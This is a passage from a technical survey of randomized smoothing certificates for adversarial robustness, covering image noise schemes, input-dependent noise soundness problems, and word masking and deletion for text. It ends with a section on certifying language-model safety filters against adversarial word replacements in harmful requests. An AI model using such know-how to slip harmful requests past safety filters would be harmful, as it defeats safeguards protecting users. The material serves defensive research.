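On ImageNet, neither kind of noise gave useful results, in large part because of the networks available. Cohen and colleagues had trained theirs at noise levels up to 1.0, where 100,000 samples of Gaussian noise cannot certify changes of more than 2.5 brightness levels. Zhang and colleagues also tried noise that depends only on the largest change to any coordinate, and proved that in high dimensions it certifies nothing unless the noise is very large or the score is almost perfect. In 2026, Lin and colleagues still described certified L-infinity radii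 as inherently small.

### What the theorems leave open

All these limits concern guarantees that must hold for every base classifier. Each proof needs only one classifier that fails, such as the one that measures average brightness, and a trained network may behave quite differently. A smoothed network can be robust to 8/255 on ImageNet without contradicting the theorems, which show only that its smoothed score and the noise distribution are not enough to prove that robustness. The Gaussian certificate uses nothing about the model except that score, as Zargarbashi and colleagues point out.

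A certificate can therefore improve by using a known property of the base classifier. Delattre and colleagues use a limit on how fast its score can change. The worst-case classifier's score then has to fall from 1 to 0 along a ramp instead of in a single step. At a smoothed score of one half, the steepest possible slope of the smoothed score is 0.40/σ without this limit, 0.38/σ if the ramp is σ wide, and 0.34/σ if it is 2σ wide. The gain is small unless the base classifier already changes slowly over distances comparable to the noise. Against L-infinity attacks, where σ has to be large, few accurate classifiers are likely to be that smooth.

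Yang and colleagues suggest that collecting more than one probability from the base classifier could also get around their theorem. The theorem covers two classes, and they leave open whether a certificate designed for many classes could do better. Current certificates for many classes compare only the top two scores and bound each separately, so the theorem applies to them too.

Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the number of dimensions before smoothing, for example with an autoencoder. The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes later work that proves better guarantees for this approach by assuming natural images lie near a surface of much lower dimension. In the thumbnail calculation, averaging blocks of pixels lowers the noise needed per pixel from 3.2 to 0.46, but it discards detail at the same rate as it removes noise. To do better,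 the reduction would have to keep the information that separates the classes while shrinking the changes an attacker can make.

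## Measuring the original model under a second noise distribution

A certificate based only on the smoothed score must hold even if the decision region is a half-space, but real decision regions can have very different shapes. In the earlier example, where the base classifier outputs 1 only in a ball of radius 10 around x, the certified radius at σ = 0.175 is 0.42, but the smoothed prediction stays the same under every change to x shorter than about 2.4.

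This waste forces people to use more noise than they need. With 100,000 samples, the half-space certificate cannot reach a radius of 1 for this classifier at any noise level. A certificate that accounted for the region's shape could reach it at σ = 0.17, where the smoothed score is within about one millionth of the original.

### Adding a second score

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also runs the base classifier on copies of x with noise from a second distribution and records how often it gives the predicted label. The method uses this frequency only to compute the certificate, so the smoothed model and its score deviation stay the same.

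Let q₀ and q₁ again be the densities of the noisy copies of x and x + v, and let s be the density of the second set of copies around x. The certificate needs the lowest smoothed score at x + v among all classifiers with the observed scores under both q₀ and s. The worst classifier f* outputs 1 where

q₁(t) < λ₁ q₀(t) + λ₂ s(t)

and 0 elsewhere, with λ₁ and λ₂ chosen to match the two scores. The proof extends the half-space argument. For any other classifier f with the same two scores, the difference between the smoothed scores of f and f* at x + v is

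∫ (f − f*) (q₁ − λ₁ q₀ − λ₂ s) dt

This is never negative, because f* is 1 exactly where the second bracket is negative.

On ImageNet, the second distribution is the smoothing noise restricted to draws of length at most T. Its density s is a constant multiple of q₀ inside the ball of radius T and zero outside, so the worst classifier compares q₁/q₀ with one threshold inside the ball and another outside. Together, the two scores show how the base classifier's errors split between short and long noise.

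If every short copy keeps its label, the worst-case classifier outputs 1 throughout the ball. The smoothed score at x + v is then at least the probability that a noisy copy of x + v lands in the ball. In the example, T = 10 gives the exact radius of 2.4. Li and colleagues prove that, with two classes, the radius is always exact if the second distribution covers exactly one class's decision region. However, choosing that distribution requires already knowing the region.

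### The concentration condition

The main theorem assumes a concentration condition, which requires the base classifier's errors to lie far from x. Let T be the length that a fixed share of Gaussian noise vectors, say half, stay within. In high dimensions, T is close to σ√d. The condition holds at x if the classifier gives the correct label everywhere within distance T of x, except on a set of zero volume.

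Under this condition, for large enough d, Li and colleagues prove that double sampling certifies an L2 radius of at least

0.02 σ√d

The smoothing noise has to be strongly norm-tilted, so that its length varies as it would for Gaussian noise in at most 30 dimensions. Its root-mean-square length is σ√d, but the lengths are skewed, and more than half the draws are shorter than 0.99σ√d. A displacement of 0.02σ√d is nearly perpendicular to most of these draws and barely lengthens them. More than half of the displaced copies therefore stay inside the ball, where the classifier is correct.

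For ImageNet, the bound is 7.8σ, which corresponds to an L-infinity radius of 0.02σ. This radius does not shrink as the number of pixels grows. The impossibility results do not rule this out, because the condition restricts the base classifier.

Plain Gaussian noise cannot achieve this growth. If the classifier is correct only inside the ball, a displacement proportional to √d moves almost the whole shell of Gaussian noise outside it. The smoothed prediction then changes, so no certificate could cover a displacement that large.

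The condition is very strong because it requires the original model to be correct almost everywhere within a distance of about σ√d of the input, which is fifty times the radius in the theorem. Smoothing adds little robustness to such a model, but it allows a proof of robustness that uses only the model's outputs.

Sampling also weakens the result. If 50,000 short copies all keep their label, the second score is above 0.99985 with 99.95 percent confidence. The remaining 0.015 percent could be errors in a half-space, and under Gaussian noise a half-space with that probability starts only 3.6σ from x in any dimension. In the paper's simulations, sampling error quickly suppresses the √d growth.

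### Double sampling on real networks

To see whether networks meet the condition, Li and colleagues tested an ImageNet network that Salman and colleagues had trained for noise of 0.5. The network classified 89 of 100 test photographs correctly without noise. For each of these 89, the researchers tried 1,000 random directions at each of many distances. For most of them, the network was almost always right up to some distance and almost always wrong beyond it.

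This supports an approximate version of the condition. But 1,000 random directions can easily miss errors that fill one ten-thousandth of the volume, and random noise rarely produces adversarial examples. The pattern was also weaker on CIFAR-10 and in networks trained on tilted noise. On CIFAR-10, a second distribution with a different noise level worked better than a truncated one.

The main tests used tilted noise for both training and smoothing. The entries are certified accuracies in percent, each the best over three noise levels:

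| L2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one score | 41.3 | 18.9 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, two scores | 42.7 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, one score | 47.0 | 33.2 | 13.7 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet, two scores | 48.4 | 35.3 | 18.7 | 5.7 |

In one ImageNet case, the better certificate allowed less noise. At a radius of 0.5, double sampling certified 47.9 percent with σ = 0.25. The single-score certificate reached 41.6 percent at that noise level and needed σ = 0.5 to reach 47.0 percent.

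The gains start from a weak baseline. On ImageNet, even the two-score results are below those Cohen and colleagues obtained with plain Gaussian noise and one score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that plain Gaussian noise with strong training still does as well as their method or slightly better. They suggest that training designed for double sampling could change this. When they applied tilted noise to the network from Salman and colleagues, double sampling roughly doubled the certified radius.

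The method needs no extra runs of the network in these tests, because it splits the usual 100,000 samples equally between the two distributions. Solving for the worst classifier adds 3 to 11 seconds per image, compared with about 200 seconds of sampling on ImageNet. More samples from the second distribution increase the radius further, whereas extra samples hardly change the single-score radius.

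### Changing the exponent of the tilted noise

Shu and colleagues varied the exponent in the tilted density:

density proportional to ‖z‖^(−2k) × exp(−‖z‖^η/c)

Li and colleagues use η = 2. Shu and colleagues show that when the concentration condition holds, smaller exponents give a larger certified radius for nearly every strength of tilt. This is because smaller exponents make the lengths more skewed, with a median further below the root mean square, so an attack can move the noise further before half of it leaves the ball.

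The order reverses on real networks, as the earlier results at a radius of 1.0 showed. The second column of this table gives the radius that the condition guarantees in high dimensions, calculated for the tilt used on ImageNet. The other columns give certified accuracies measured on ImageNet, in percent.

| Exponent η | Radius if the condition holds | Accuracy at 1.5 | at 2.5 | at 3.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
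| 1 | 0.43σ√d | 22.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.29σ√d | 23.3 | 11.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.16σ√d | 23.9 | 13.2 | 6.8 |
| 8 | none | 24.6 | 14.5 | 8.6 |

Real networks make errors on some of the longer noise vectors, and a small exponent produces more very long vectors. Larger exponents gave higher smoothed scores, and also larger radii from the same scores. The biggest improvement over η = 2 was 6.4 points, from 2.2 to 8.6 percent at a radius of 3.25.

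However, plain Gaussian noise with double sampling certified 10.1 percent at that radius, so the higher exponent mostly recovers what the tilt had lost. The advantage of double sampling over a single score also shrinks as η grows. All of these tests used 50,000 samples from each distribution, so changing the exponent requires no extra samples.

### Separating the two jobs of the noise

Standard smoothing uses one noise distribution both to define the smoothed model and to gather information for its certificate. More noise gives more information about distant parts of the decision boundary, but it also changes the model's predictions. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) proposes keeping the smoothing noise fixed and measuring the base classifier's scores under as many other distributions as needed. Each additional score reduces the set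 of classifiers the certificate has to cover, so the certificate can only improve, apart from sampling error. The smoothed model's accuracy stays the same because its noise doesn't change.

They show what a single distribution misses using an example with uniform noise in an L2 ball and a cone-shaped misclassified region whose tip touches the input. A narrow cone contains almost none of the noise, so the smoothed model is hardly at risk. In high dimensions, however, the single-score certificate guarantees only a score near 0, although the true score after the attack is near 1. This gap is partly because they keep the ball's radius fixed as d grows, which reduces the noise on each pixel and means the ball barely overlaps its displaced copy.

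They also looked for such slack on CIFAR-10, using networks that Yang and colleagues had trained on uniform noise. Where the single-score certificate is exact, slightly wider noise must lower the score. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the score rose when they increased the noise radius by 0.05. Sampling error weakens this evidence, because it alone would make the score appear to rise about half the time if the two scores were almost equal.

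With enough distributions, the certificate can come as close as desired to the exact answer. The proof divides the input space into small cubes and measures the score in each one. Even two cubes per side would require 2^3,072 distributions for a CIFAR-10 image, each with its own samples. Prior knowledge can reduce the number sharply. For example, two distributions are enough if the boundary is a cone with its tip at the input. Ettedgui and colleagues did not implement the certificates, because fitting one multiplier per distribution is still a hard optimization problem.

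### Using the slope of the smoothed score

The length of the smoothed score's gradient is its steepest slope. Among classifiers with a given smoothed score, a half-space has the largest possible slope, so a smaller measured slope rules it out. Levine, Kumar and colleagues prove in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) that the worst classifier is then a slab, which outputs 1 between two parallel planes and 0 outside them.

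A slope of zero gives the largest gain. The planes are then equally far from x, and each cuts off half of the errors:

| Smoothed score | Radius from the score alone | Radius if the slope is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ | 1.27σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |

At best, a score of 0.8 certifies about the same radius as 0.9 did before. If the original score is 1, the certificate can then tolerate twice the deviation from it at that radius, about 0.2 instead of 0.1. Levine and colleagues regard this modest gain as a negative result, because no certificate can get more from the score and the gradient. The slope at x also reveals little about the ball around x. In the earlier example at σ = 0.18, the slope at x is zero, but using it raises the certified radius only from about 0.03 to 0.11, while the smoothed prediction stays the same for changes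 up to 0.70.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues independently derived the same L2 certificate in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020). They also computed the certified region in each direction and found that it extends furthest along the gradient and least in the opposite direction. The L2 radius depends only on the shortest direction, so it gained little, but certified L1 radii improved substantially. They also showed that knowing every higher derivative at x would determine the Gaussian-smoothed score everywhere, and hence the exact safe region, although this would require infinitely many measurements.

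Measuring the slope takes many samples. Levine and colleagues multiply pairs of noise vectors together and need a number of samples proportional to d. They used 100 million noisy copies for images of only 49 pixels. They also propose a modified smoothing method for which the number of samples does not depend directly on d, but it improved certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet only marginally. Mohapatra and colleagues use an estimator that needs a number of samples proportional to √d. They used 200,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet.

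Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, apply the idea to models that predict a number. They certify that the smoothed prediction moves by no more than a chosen tolerance. Let C be the variance of the base model's outputs under the noise, and G the length of the smoothed prediction's gradient. An attack of L2 size R can then move the prediction by at most

R G + √(C − σ²G²) × √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²)

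The first term is the movement due to the slope. The slope accounts for σ²G² of the variance, and the second term bounds the movement due to the rest. If the tolerance is half the standard deviation of the outputs, using only the variance gives a radius of 0.47σ. If the slope is also known to be zero, the radius rises to 0.80σ.

In one test, a network predicted the rotation angle of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 degrees. The average certified radius was 0.210 with the gradient and 0.090 without it. In another, a network estimated age from photographs, with a tolerance of six years, and the average radii were 2.15 and 1.65. These certificates also use known limits on the output. The age test used 5,000 noisy copies per image, far fewer than the classification methods use.

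The larger radius for digits came with more noise. The best noise level was 0.75 with the gradient and 0.06 without it. Among images certified at a radius of 0.05, the average error was 4.4 degrees with the gradient and 3.5 degrees without it. The certificate is centred on the smoothed prediction, so it does not limit how far that prediction can be from the original model's. An earlier method, α-smoothing, certifies that the smoothed output under attack stays near the original model's output on the clean input. Its average radius on the digits was 0.120.

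Zhang and Frank's confidence intervals are exact only in the limit of many samples. In a check on 100 digits at σ = 0.5, an attack within the certified radius broke the guarantee for two.

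## Noise that adapts to the input

Nearly all the smoothed models so far use one noise level for every input, but no single level suits every input. Suppose one input is at distance 4 from a flat boundary, and another is in the middle of a strip of width 1, with the other label on both sides. With 100,000 samples, certifying a radius of 4 for the first input requires σ of at least 1.05. At that level, only 37 percent of the second input's noisy copies stay in the strip, so the smoothed model gives it the other label. At σ = 0.2, the second input gets a certified radius of 0.45, close to its true distance of 0.5, but the first cannot get more than 0.76.

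High noise also hurts some classes more than others, because it shrinks regions surrounded by another label. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) cite CIFAR-10 tests in which accuracy on cats fell from 67 percent at σ = 0.12 to 22 percent at σ = 1.0. Accuracy on ships was still 68 percent at σ = 1.0.

The obvious remedy is to choose σ separately for each input. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) starts from the σ used in training and adjusts it step by step to increase the certified radius at the given image. The search lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.368 for one image and raised it from 0.25 to 0.423 for another.

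### Why the ordinary certificate fails

The Gaussian certificate compares noisy copies of x with noisy copies of x + v at the same noise level. If the model computes the noise level σ from its input, an attacker who changes the input also changes σ.

Súkeník and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the ordinary certificate fails because σ varies with the input. The base classifier outputs 1 within distance 1 of the origin and 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), with σ = 20, noisy samples almost never land in the disc, and the ordinary formula certifies label 0 within a radius of about 77. The origin is 50 away, inside that radius, but σ there is 0.25, so noisy samples almost never leave the disc and the smoothed label is 1. If σ were 20 everywhere, the certificate would be correct, because the smoothed model would label the origin 0.

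The same example shows how searching for the largest radius can move the smoothed model away from the original. If the search at the origin starts with a large σ, most noisy copies land outside the disc and label 0 leads. More noise then keeps increasing the radius, and the smoothed model ends up with a very large radius for a label the original model does not give. Alfarra and colleagues' objective holds the label fixed, but their algorithm uses whichever class leads at each step.

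Even when the label is right, choosing the noise level with the largest radius may not keep the scores close to the original model's. Near a flat boundary, as shown earlier, more noise increases the score deviation without changing the exact radius. A user who wants to stay close to the original scores should choose the smallest noise level that certifies the radius they need.

### Remembering earlier inputs

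Alfarra and colleagues recognise that the ordinary certificate does not cover their model, so they add a memory that stores every input the system has seen, with its label and certified ball. If a new input falls inside a stored ball that has a different label, the system gives it the stored label and shrinks its ball to fit inside the stored one. If the new input lies outside the stored ball but the two balls overlap, the system shrinks the new ball until they no longer overlap.

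On CIFAR-10, with the networks unchanged, choosing σ for each image raised certified accuracy from 40.1 to 47.8 percent at an L2 radius of 0.5 and from 29.2 to 38.3 percent at 0.75. Clean accuracy fell from 79.9 to 77.2 percent. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 49.0 to 53.6 percent. The memory never changed a label or a radius in these tests.

That last result is weaker than it sounds because test images lie far apart. Súkeník and colleagues point out that every CIFAR-10 test image could have a radius of 4 or 5 without any overlaps. The memory would allow these radii too, although nothing about the classifier justifies them, because a guarantee that comes from the memory doesn't require radii from the Gaussian formula.

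The memory also has practical drawbacks. It grows with every input, and the answers depend on the order in which inputs arrive, which an attacker may be able to influence. Two phones running the same model can give different labels to nearby images unless they share their memories, and restarting a system erases its past guarantees. The memory protects a clean image only if the system receives it before the attacked version. If the attacked version comes first, the system stores that version's label, whether it is right or wrong.

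A related method by Wang and colleagues (2021) divides the input space into regions with one noise level each and keeps every certified ball inside a single region. This makes the certificate valid, but the method creates the regions as test inputs arrive, so it also needs storage and depends on the order of the inputs.

### How slowly the noise level may vary

A memory would be unnecessary if σ changed so slowly that the noise at x and at x + v was almost the same. Súkeník and colleagues worked out how slow that has to be. Let σ₀ be the noise level at x and σ₁ the level at x + v. When the two differ, the worst base classifier is no longer a half-space. If σ₁ is the smaller, this classifier gives the wrong label inside a ball centred at

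x + σ₀² / (σ₀² − σ₁²) × v

As v shrinks to zero, the centre moves to x, and the classifier responds only to the length of the noise. In high dimensions, that is enough to defeat the certificate. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, give or take 0.35, and noise with σ = 0.45 has a length of about 24.9. A classifier can therefore separate the two noise levels by outputting 1 for points more than 26.3 from x and 0 for closer points. Its smoothed score at x is above 0.9999 with σ = 0.5 and below 0.0001 with σ = 0.45.

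For a smoothed score p in d dimensions, the certificate can survive only if σ₁/σ₀ is above roughly

1 − √( ln(1/(1 − p)) / d )

A similar limit applies when σ₁ is larger than σ₀. The exact version of their bound gives these minimum ratios, with ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256 pixels:

| Smoothed score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
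| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |

A CIFAR-10 image with a score of 0.999 loses its certificate if σ drops by 5 percent anywhere in the ball. Keeping the drop below 5 percent is necessary but not sufficient, since certifying a useful distance requires the noise levels to be closer still.

Súkeník and colleagues turn this into a valid certificate by limiting how much the logarithm of σ can change per unit of distance. If the limit is r, every input at distance R from x has a noise level between σ₀e^(−rR) and σ₀e^(rR), and checking these two extremes covers everything in between. The resulting radius is never larger than the ordinary one at the same score and σ₀. In their main CIFAR-10 comparison, r was 0.01, so the noise levels for an all-black and an all-white image, which are 55 apart, can differ by a factor of at most 1.74.

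Higher resolution makes the limit tighter. If the same pictures have more pixels, the distances between them grow like √d, so the average σ must also grow like √d to certify comparable changes. Within a certified ball, σ may vary by a proportion of only about 1/√d. Since the ball's radius grows like √d, r must shrink like 1/d. The total variation permitted between two typical pictures therefore shrinks like 1/√d, even though they are farther apart. *SmoothMix* (2021) proves separately that small differences in σ ruin the certificate in high dimensions.

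In their experiments, Súkeník and colleagues set σ according to an image's average distance from its 20 nearest training images. With base noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher than with constant noise, mainly near the radius where the sampling cap normally cuts it off. At 0.5, the results were generally worse. Neither clean accuracy nor the differences between classes changed significantly at any level.

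### Choosing among a few fixed levels

The limit on σ does not apply if every input in the certified ball gets the same noise level. In *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Jeong and Shin (2023) use a short list of levels and try the highest first. If the top label's smoothed score at that level exceeds a threshold, the system returns that label. Otherwise it tries the next level down. The certified radius is the smaller of two distances: the ordinary radius at the level that returned the label, and how far an attacker would have to move the input before any higher level confidently returned a different label.

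In one comparison, this cascade and a fine-tuned denoiser together raised clean accuracy from 30.6 to 72.5 percent and certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 2.0 from 12.6 to 14.1 percent. But the cascade always keeps the highest noise level that passes the threshold, even when a lower one would certify as much and stay closer to the original model's scores.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) trains a second network to choose the noise level for each input, and smooths that network too. On CIFAR-10, this selector runs on copies of the image at noise level 1.0 and chooses 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 by a vote across the copies. The classifier then runs on fresh copies at the chosen level. Both stages denoise their copies first. The ordinary Gaussian certificate gives one radius within which the selector's choice stays the same, and another within which the classifier's label stays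 the same at that level. The system's certified radius is the smaller of the two.

The proof is short because every attacked image within the smaller radius gets the same noise level as the clean one, so the certificate for constant noise applies. Splitting the permitted failure probability equally between the two stages barely reduces the radius, from 0.828 to 0.827 at a score of 0.8 and σ = 1. Sun and colleagues also formalized their proofs in Lean, a proof checker. The method's flexibility comes from keeping σ constant around each input. Sun and colleagues credit it to a proof based on slopes instead of the Neyman–Pearson argument, but the worst case of Súkeník and colleagues also becomes an ordinary half-space when the two noise levels are equal. Keeping σ constant around each input also means that an image close to a border between two noise levels has a certified radius near zero.

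To train the selector, Sun and colleagues computed which level gave each training image the largest certified radius, using only 100 noisy copies per level. They tested the system with an unchanged classifier and with one fine-tuned for the chosen levels. These are the CIFAR-10 results, in percent:

| L2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
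| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Selector, unchanged classifier | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 3.5 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Selector, fine-tuned classifier | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 6.7 |

The paper's headline gain of 15.6 percent at radius 0.5 is a relative improvement over the cascade, equal to 6.1 percentage points. A fixed noise level of 0.5, without fine-tuning, did better than either version of the selector at every radius in the table up to 1.25, but the selector lets the same model cover larger radii as well. On ImageNet, even the fine-tuned version trailed the best fixed level at every radius reported. At radius 2.0, it certified 17.0 percent, compared with 24.0 percent for a fixed level of 1.0 and 25.2 percent for the cascade.

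Part of the loss probably arises because the selector has to estimate how much noise an image can tolerate from very noisy copies of it. An unstable choice of noise level limits the radius even when the classifier is confident. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 41.3 to 35.0 percent with four noise levels instead of three. It rose to 48.4 percent with only the levels 0.25 and 0.5, but the system then certified nothing at radius 1.75 or beyond.

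Certifying an image took 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 seconds for constant noise and 20.2 seconds for the cascade, all with 10,000 noisy copies. Training took much more computation. On ImageNet, finding the best noise level for the training images took 128 graphics cards about 42 hours.

Another valid way to adapt is to share out a fixed amount of information about the input. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, let a model take several noisy looks at an image and use the earlier ones to decide what to do in the later ones. If the looks have noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the certificate is the same as for a single look with noise level σ, where

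1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

Two looks at 0.71 each, for example, certify as much as one look at 0.5. The rule already accounts for any influence an attack has on the first look. This scheme fixes the noise levels in advance and adapts only the processing. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies the idea to the steps of an image generator. It uses a version of the rule that lets later noise levels depend on earlier results, as long as the total stays under a preset limit.

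### Noise that differs by pixel

Noise can also vary within an image, with less on the pixels that matter most to the model. Of the noise levels, only the smallest then affects the L2 radius for Gaussian noise, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) proves. *ANCER* (Eiras et al., 2021) proposes measuring the volume of the whole certified ellipsoid instead. Expressed as a length, this volume gives the same radius formula, but with the geometric mean of the noise levels in place of the smallest.

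The same change in noise can affect the two measures very differently. If the smoothed score stays the same, lowering the noise on one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the radius by 80 percent but the volume measure by only 0.05 percent. Eiras and colleagues also propose a stricter test, under which one certificate is better than another only if its region contains the other's. The ellipsoid in this example fails that test because it lies inside the original ball.

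Extra noise on the other pixels can increase the certified radius only by raising the smoothed score. Adding this noise is equivalent to first averaging the base classifier over it and then smoothing the result equally in all directions. The first step alone makes the classifier differ from the original model.

Hong and colleagues tested this in 2025 with asymmetric noise. One version used a fixed pattern with less noise in the centre of the image than at the edges, and another learned a single pattern for the whole dataset. Both certified a substantially larger volume than equal noise did. The learned pattern also improved the certified radius modestly, but the fixed pattern improved it only slightly on some data and did worse than equal noise on CIFAR-10.

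Their large gains come from a third version, in which a network computes the noise for each image, and these gains do remain when measured by radius. At an L2 radius of 2.25 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 65 percent, against 23 percent for the best earlier method in their comparison. But this version has the soundness problem already described for L1 attacks. The certificate assumes that the model keeps the clean image's noise settings, while the model under attack computes its settings from the altered image. The certificate therefore doesn't cover the model an attacker faces, although Hong and colleagues argue that fixing the settings in this way makes it sound without a memory.

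The noise settings can even encode the predicted class. The network chooses an average shift for each pixel as well as a noise level, and the certificate ignores the shift because a shift that is the same for every input does no harm. Suppose the network classifies the clean image with an unprotected model, then shifts every pixel up by nearly 1 for one class and down by nearly 1 for the other. A base classifier that reads only the average brightness recovers the class from almost every noisy copy, even at a noise level of 1, and 100,000 samples certify a radius of 3.8. Yet any tiny change to the image that fools the unprotected model reverses the shift and the final answer.

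There is no evidence that the trained network does exactly this, but Hong and colleagues report that it produces large shifts to compensate for strong noise, which keeps objects recognisable. Their percentages therefore cannot count as certified accuracy for a deployed classifier. A smoothed selector like that of Sun and colleagues could choose among a few fixed noise patterns and keep the guarantee valid, but it would have to rely on the kind of pattern that gained little when measured by radius.

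## Masking words in text

Text has no pixel values to add noise to, so many methods mask words instead. They independently replace each word with a mask symbol with probability q, then average the base classifier's score over the masked copies. An attack of size k replaces any k words with any others. Some of the methods below work on tokens, the words or pieces of words into which language models split text. As with pixel noise, a higher q reduces how much an attack can shift the score but leaves the model less of the original input.

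### When two masked texts coincide

Suppose an attacker changes "the acting is superb" to "the acting is wooden", and we mask the same positions in both versions. If the mask hides the last word, the two copies are identical, and the base classifier gives them the same score. If the attacker replaces k words, the copies coincide whenever the mask hides all k, which happens with probability q^k. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the average can fall by at most

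score shift = 1 − q^k

This is also the total variation distance between the two sets of masked copies, because a copy that shows a replaced word can come from only one of the two texts. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that the smoothed score alone cannot give a better guarantee.

With two classes, a smoothed score of p certifies the prediction against k replaced words if p − (1 − q^k) exceeds one half. For a score of 0.99, q^k must exceed 0.51. The last column applies this condition to a film review of 231 words, the average length in the IMDB dataset.

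| Replaced words | Lowest masking rate q | Words still visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 113 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 66 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 29 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 8 |

A higher score barely increases the number of words that can be certified. Even with a perfect score, q^k must exceed 0.5, so at a masking rate q of 0.9, scores of 0.99 and 1 both certify six words. *CR-UTP* (2024) explains the 0.5 limit by considering an attacker who knows a word that fools the classifier whenever it is visible. The smoothed prediction stays the same only if the mask hides that word more than half the time.

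### What the remaining eighth can tell

Certifying five replaced words means hiding about seven eighths of the text. Whether the model can still score 0.99 depends on how many words point to the answer. Suppose the base classifier outputs 1 if it sees at least one of m clue words, and 0 otherwise. The mask hides all of them with probability q^m, which is the score deviation. The condition that deviation and shift sum to less than one half becomes

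q^m + (1 − q^k) < 1/2

If the text has only one clue word and the attacker may replace one word, the left side is q + 1 − q = 1 at every masking rate, so no certificate is possible. This is the right result, because replacing that word changes the answer. Certifying against one replaced word requires at least five clue words, and certifying against five replaced words requires at least 23, with a masking rate of about 0.92.

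### Deleting words instead

Masked copies keep the length of the text, so copies of a text and of a longer version never coincide. If the noise deletes words instead, they can. This gives certificates against inserted and removed words too. At a deletion rate of q, the smoothed score after an attack on k words is at least:

| Attack | Guaranteed score | Largest k at q = 0.9, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
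| Replacing k words | p − (1 − q^k) | 6 |
| Inserting k words | q^k × p | 6 |
| Removing k words | 1 − (1 − p)/q^k | 37 |

The second row holds because the noise deletes all k inserted words with probability q^k, which leaves an ordinary noisy copy of the original text. Removing words has less effect because the noise would have deleted most of them anyway.

*CERT-ED* (2024) uses one deletion rate for all texts. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate for longer texts, so that about the same number of words remains. An attacker can then change the deletion rate by changing the text's length, the same problem that invalidated some input-dependent certificates for images. In *AdaptDel*, each edit changes the length by at most one word, so the method can check every possible combination of insertions, removals and replacements.

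Huang and colleagues compared these methods using RoBERTa, a standard language model, fine-tuned separately for each kind of noise. Each entry gives the accuracy in percent, then the average number of certified word changes, with misclassified texts counted as zero. The masking certificate covers only replacements.

| Task | No smoothing | Masking, 90% | Deletion, 90% | Deletion rate rising with length |
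|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, one to five stars | 69.3 | 57.2 / 0.6 | 58.6 / 0.8 | 57.0 / 1.0 |
| IMDB reviews, positive or negative | 93.5 | 86.9 / 2.3 | 88.3 / 2.4 | 88.0 / 2.9 |
| Spam detection | 98.0 | 97.7 / 5.1 | 97.8 / 5.0 | 97.7 / 6.3 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2 | 97.9 / 4.8 | 98.2 / 4.9 | 97.9 / 5.7 |

Spam detection lost almost no accuracy, and its average of about five certified changes is close to the maximum of six for a fixed deletion rate of 90 percent. When the researchers raised the minimum deletion rate to 95 percent, only about 11 words of an average email remained, but accuracy was still 97.7 percent and the average certificate grew to 11.6 changes. On Yelp, the same rate reduced accuracy to 48.4 percent and certified an average of only 1.4 changes. A likely reason is that many words in a spam email indicate that it is spam, while the difference between a three-star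 and a four-star review may depend on a few words.

As in the image tests, these losses combine the effects of averaging and training, and they do not measure agreement with the original model.

Smoothing also helped against actual attacks, which had limited queries to the model but could exceed the certified number of changes. On 200 IMDB reviews, an attack that swaps important words for similar ones cut accuracy from 94 to 10 percent for an unsmoothed network with adversarial training, and from 88 to 43 percent with masking.

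### Language models as safety filters

Chen and colleagues certify safety filters, here language models prompted to label a user's request safe or unsafe. They mask random tokens, and a second model fills in the gaps before the filter reads the text. (*CluCERT* (2025) similarly puts words of similar meaning in place of the masked ones.)

Harmful requests are often short, and the harm may depend on two words, such as an action and its target. With two clue words and a decision threshold of one half, no masking rate can certify even one replaced word. The researchers therefore lower the threshold τ to 0.000046, so the filter labels a request unsafe if more than about one masked copy in 22,000 looks unsafe. In the clue-word example, the condition becomes

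q^k − q^m > τ

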